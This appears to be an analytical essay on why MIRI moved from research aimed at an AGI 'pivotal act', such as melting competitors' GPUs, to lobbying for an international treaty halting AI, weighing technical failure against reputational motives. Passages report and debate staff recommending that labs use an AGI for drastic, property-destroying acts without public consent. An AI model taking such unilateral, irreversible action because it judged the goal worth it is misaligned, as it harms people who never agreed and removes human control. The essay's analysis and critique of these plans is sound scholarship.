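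MIRI had therefore held the document back for four and a half years and released it after its research had failed. Critch had published his first essay against pivotal acts only six weeks before the release. If that criticism had made MIRI more cautious, it probably would not have published a document about a worldwide veto so soon afterward.

The text also suggests that the earlier delay may have been meant to protect MIRI's relationships with AI developers. In it, Yudkowsky criticised Larry Page of Google and wrote that Elon Musk had started an arms race and "probably got us all killed". In 2017 MIRI was working on a joint project with DeepMind, which Google owned, and its staff were making relationships with leading developers a larger part of their strategy. MIRI never gave this as its reason, but concern about those relationships fits the word "sensitive" at least as well as fear of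 public ridicule does.

### When the research failed

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the project begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether to blame the theory, MIRI's execution, or the difficulty of the subject. The work was also progressing too slowly given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. Some researchers left, while others tried to rescue the project or began different experiments.

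An employee gave a similar account in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), saying the research push was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. The employee was speaking personally, and dated the work to 2020 and 2021, whereas MIRI dates its start to 2017.

The admission came nine months before Yudkowsky spoke to Ngo about melting GPUs, sixteen months before Critch's first essay and more than two years before the *TIME* article, so those events can't have caused it. Private criticism might have come earlier, but MIRI was not short of money. It had received roughly $6.4 million that year: $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. Because of this support, it decided not to hold a winter fundraiser until its plans were more settled.

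MIRI's admission to donors that three years of work had mostly failed was embarrassing, which makes it more credible than a flattering explanation would be. But the admission also fit MIRI's usual message that alignment is extremely hard, so the embarrassment should not add too much to its credibility.

The possibilities MIRI listed were all technical, such as supporting a wider range of research or committing to a completely new approach. It did not propose turning to governments or announce that it had rejected pivotal acts. Technical failure explains why MIRI stopped concentrating on its old research, but it doesn't fully explain why it chose policy work instead.

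Yudkowsky gave a clue in a discussion that MIRI published in late 2021. Asked whether his pessimism came mainly from technical or social difficulties, he said technical. Even if a few projects cooperated, he thought, neither they nor a few major governments "who aren't willing to start nuclear wars over things" could stop somebody else from building a lethal AGI between three months and two years later.

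He made this remark more than a year before the 2023 *TIME* article, in which he asked governments to accept a risk of war to stop AGI. He already thought they would need to accept that risk, and he apparently expected them to refuse.

### Why MIRI turned to governments

In January 2024, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, said that MIRI had changed its strategy during 2023. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. MIRI would probably prioritize policy and communications over research, but would continue some technical work.

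He gave two reasons. MIRI had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public conversation about AI had gone better than expected. He described MIRI's earlier hope as an "AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation", apparently something like a pivotal act. MIRI had preferred it because a worldwide agreement looked hard to reach and enforce.

As evidence of the political opening, Bourgon cited the release of ChatGPT and the public warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a Senate forum Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

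Hinton's warnings, the companies' statement and the Senate forum all came after the *TIME* article, too late to explain Yudkowsky's own proposal. When he wrote the article, he had seen the reaction to ChatGPT and to his February podcast interview, and he mentioned that many non-specialists had responded sensibly. New openings explain MIRI's reorganisation better than they explain his decision to call for a treaty.

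Bourgon did not cite a slower takeoff as a reason, or say that developers had no right to act alone. MIRI's researchers still thought time was short, and their median estimate in a poll that autumn was nine years until AGI.

He cited public reaction as encouragement, noting that the *TIME* article had been the magazine's most visited page for a week. Visits are a poor measure of approval, because people also click on articles they find ridiculous. But journalists had just mocked Yudkowsky for demanding an enforced worldwide ban, and MIRI responded by making such a ban its main objective. If fear of ridicule had driven its planning, MIRI would more likely have chosen a different objective.

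MIRI also changed how it used its staff, which new wording alone would not have required. It expanded its communications team and set up a technical governance team. The new team began with questions such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power used for advanced AI. MIRI (2025) described the work as finding ways to halt superintelligence, "from high-level plans to granular details", and discussing them with policymakers.

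Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to Bourgon's announcement. She thought MIRI was better suited to research in the medium and long term, and expected it to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building scientific agreement than by hoping for major regulation within three years. Her objection was about effectiveness. MIRI published it, which suggests that the announcement did not hide every disagreement, but outsiders don't know whether other staff had unpublished concerns about reputation.

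In 2026 Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed a statement on behalf of MIRI that policymakers had only recently learned of the danger. That fits Bourgon's account from two years earlier, but it comes from the same people, so it adds little independent support.

### Another history of MIRI's plans

A participant in an online discussion divided MIRI's history into four plans:

1. **About 2000 to 2004.** Build an AI that can improve itself as quickly as possible, and trust it to discover what is good.
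2. **About 2004 to 2016.** Work out how to give such an AI humane values, then let it reshape the world.
3. **About 2016 to 2021.** Solve enough of alignment to build a limited AGI, and use it for a pivotal act.
4. **Since about 2021.** Persuade the great powers to enforce a ban on large training runs, and use the time to produce smarter humans who can solve alignment.

The participant attributed the last change to technical pessimism. MIRI could not work out even the limited alignment that a pivotal act required, so its leaders thought they might as well try outreach.

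Bourgon agrees about the technical problem but also mentions the political opening, and dates the turn to policy to 2023. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for new plans and publishing its views, so the participant's date is reasonable for the search but too early for the decision to turn to policy.

The two accounts also differ over who would have built the limited AGI. The participant's third plan suggests that MIRI would have, but MIRI had denied that it was trying to develop one. It had not always ruled this out, since its 2013 mission statement allowed it to build a smarter-than-human AI "as necessary", although Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, hoped this would never be necessary. Another participant, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, remembered the plan as doing research, building up the field and improving the judgement of important decision-makers.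 The four-part history may therefore mix what MIRI was doing with what its leaders hoped some careful project would eventually do.

Wei Dai had argued against MIRI's plan since 2004. His *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) also attributes MIRI's change mainly to new evidence that alignment was difficult, though it argues that the plan was bad even without that evidence. Dai had no obvious reason to protect MIRI's image, but he was an outside observer and could be wrong about its motives.

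### MIRI staff kept recommending pivotal acts

MIRI's research had failed by the end of 2020, but the idea of a pivotal act survived. In 2022, after Critch's essays, MIRI challenged AGI companies to explain their plans, and somebody in the discussion asked for MIRI's own. Bensinger replied that MIRI had no organisational plan for solving alignment, but he recommended that frontier companies aim for a pivotal act. He said they should choose the act that would be easiest to align an AI to perform, among those that would end the period of danger.

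He supported this with a rule from Arbital that the least dangerous plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AGI, even if another plan involves fewer physical risks. The rule could favour an act that destroys a great deal of property but requires only engineering over one that requires the AGI to understand human psychology. Under this rule, public outrage matters only if it makes the act less likely to succeed, so someone who follows the rule will not drop an act merely because it sounds terrible.

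One reader objected that saying humanity needs a pivotal act is very different from recommending one to AI companies. The reader thought that such an act would require exceptional judgement, and that these companies had already shown poor judgement by making AI more powerful.

The idea still had some support in 2025. In the discussion of Dai's essay, a participant who had signed a public statement against superintelligence wrote that nobody should build an AGI, but that if somebody was going to do it anyway, it might be right to build one first, provided that one could really align it. The participant considered a limited AGI a bad plan because it was so difficult. A major technical advance could therefore make the idea attractive again, as the technical explanation predicts. Such an advance would not change the mind of somebody who had abandoned the idea because no private group has the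 right to act.

Dai replied that people tend to think of themselves as careful and others as reckless. He would have been more comfortable if thousands of researchers had examined the design over many years, as they do with new encryption methods, but MIRI's wish for speed and secrecy had ruled that out. Another commenter objected that a project to build such an AI would endanger the whole world by doing something most people did not want. MIRI may have changed its plan because of such objections, but it did not mention them when it explained the change.

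### What changed between a pivotal act and a treaty?

In 2017 Yudkowsky imagined a trustworthy developer acting on its own judgement, but by 2023 he wanted governments to act under an international agreement. He still accepted force, and the later treaty clauses allow it too. Both plans have the same immediate purpose, to prevent anyone from building a catastrophic AI.

The shift from developers to governments looks like a concession to Critch, who had argued that developers should not plan to use force on their own. The technical failure alone could also explain it. A developer can carry out a pivotal act only if it has a powerful AGI that it can control. Without one, it can't stop anybody in Russia or China. Governments already have inspectors, sanctions and armies, so anyone who still wants a worldwide halt has to turn to them.

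Whatever MIRI's motive was, a treaty also partly addresses the objection about consent. If the major powers negotiate a rule in public, many more people have a say in it than if a company's leaders decide in private. But a country that refuses to sign the treaty hasn't consented to it, just as it wouldn't have consented to a developer's veto.

### Laboratories and the limits of the evidence

MIRI never had an AGI, so the plans of companies that might build one matter more. The best evidence would be the companies' records from before any public controversy, such as emails or court exhibits in which executives discuss what they would do about competitors. Yudkowsky's 2017 document contains one second-hand remark about such plans. As he understood it, Demis Hassabis had explicitly wanted DeepMind to have a large enough lead that competitors could not easily catch up, until Musk helped start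 a race.

A company can use a lead over its competitors to test its system for longer or to make more money, so the remark is no evidence that Hassabis meant to stop anyone by force. Critch's account of laboratories' views is also second-hand, and we can't infer from a company's silence about force whether it has a plan to use it.

The evidence about MIRI comes mainly from people explaining their own decisions. An invented example shows how little a stated reason may prove. Suppose that technical failure and reputational caution are equally likely at first, and that no other explanation is possible. A group whose research really failed has a 90% chance of giving that as its reason. A group protecting its reputation has a 60% chance of giving the same reason, because it sounds respectable. After hearing the explanation, the probability that technical failure was the real cause is

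0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

The explanation raises the probability only from 50% to 60%. The timing of the 2020 admission is stronger evidence, because MIRI could not change the order of events to suit its account.

MIRI also chose which documents to release. *Six Dimensions* was a reply to one researcher, lightly edited before publication, and is weaker evidence of MIRI's private plans than board minutes would be. Even in 2020, MIRI acknowledged that its public research did not represent its work as a whole. Yudkowsky still has not disclosed his alternative to melting GPUs, so outsiders cannot tell whether he abandoned it, or why.

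Financial records might show a cost that MIRI's leaders did not mention, but the figures are hard to compare. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its first fundraiser since 2019 raised about $1.8 million from individual supporters and $3.4 million with matching donations. MIRI had hoped for $6 million but called this the strongest fundraising result in its history. Further support helped roughly triple its reserves. In 2020, however, it had received about $6.4 million without a formal campaign. The totals don't show whether a particular funder left because of the *TIME* article, and money raised in 2025 can't explain a decision made in 2023.

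MIRI is also hard to generalise from. Its leaders were confident that AI would kill everyone and took pride in speaking bluntly, so they were less likely than most people to give up a plan because it sounded extreme. A policy group that depended on invitations from Congress might have dropped the same plan after one bad meeting. It would have had little reason to publish its decision, so a history based on published accounts will tend to miss the groups most affected by reputation.
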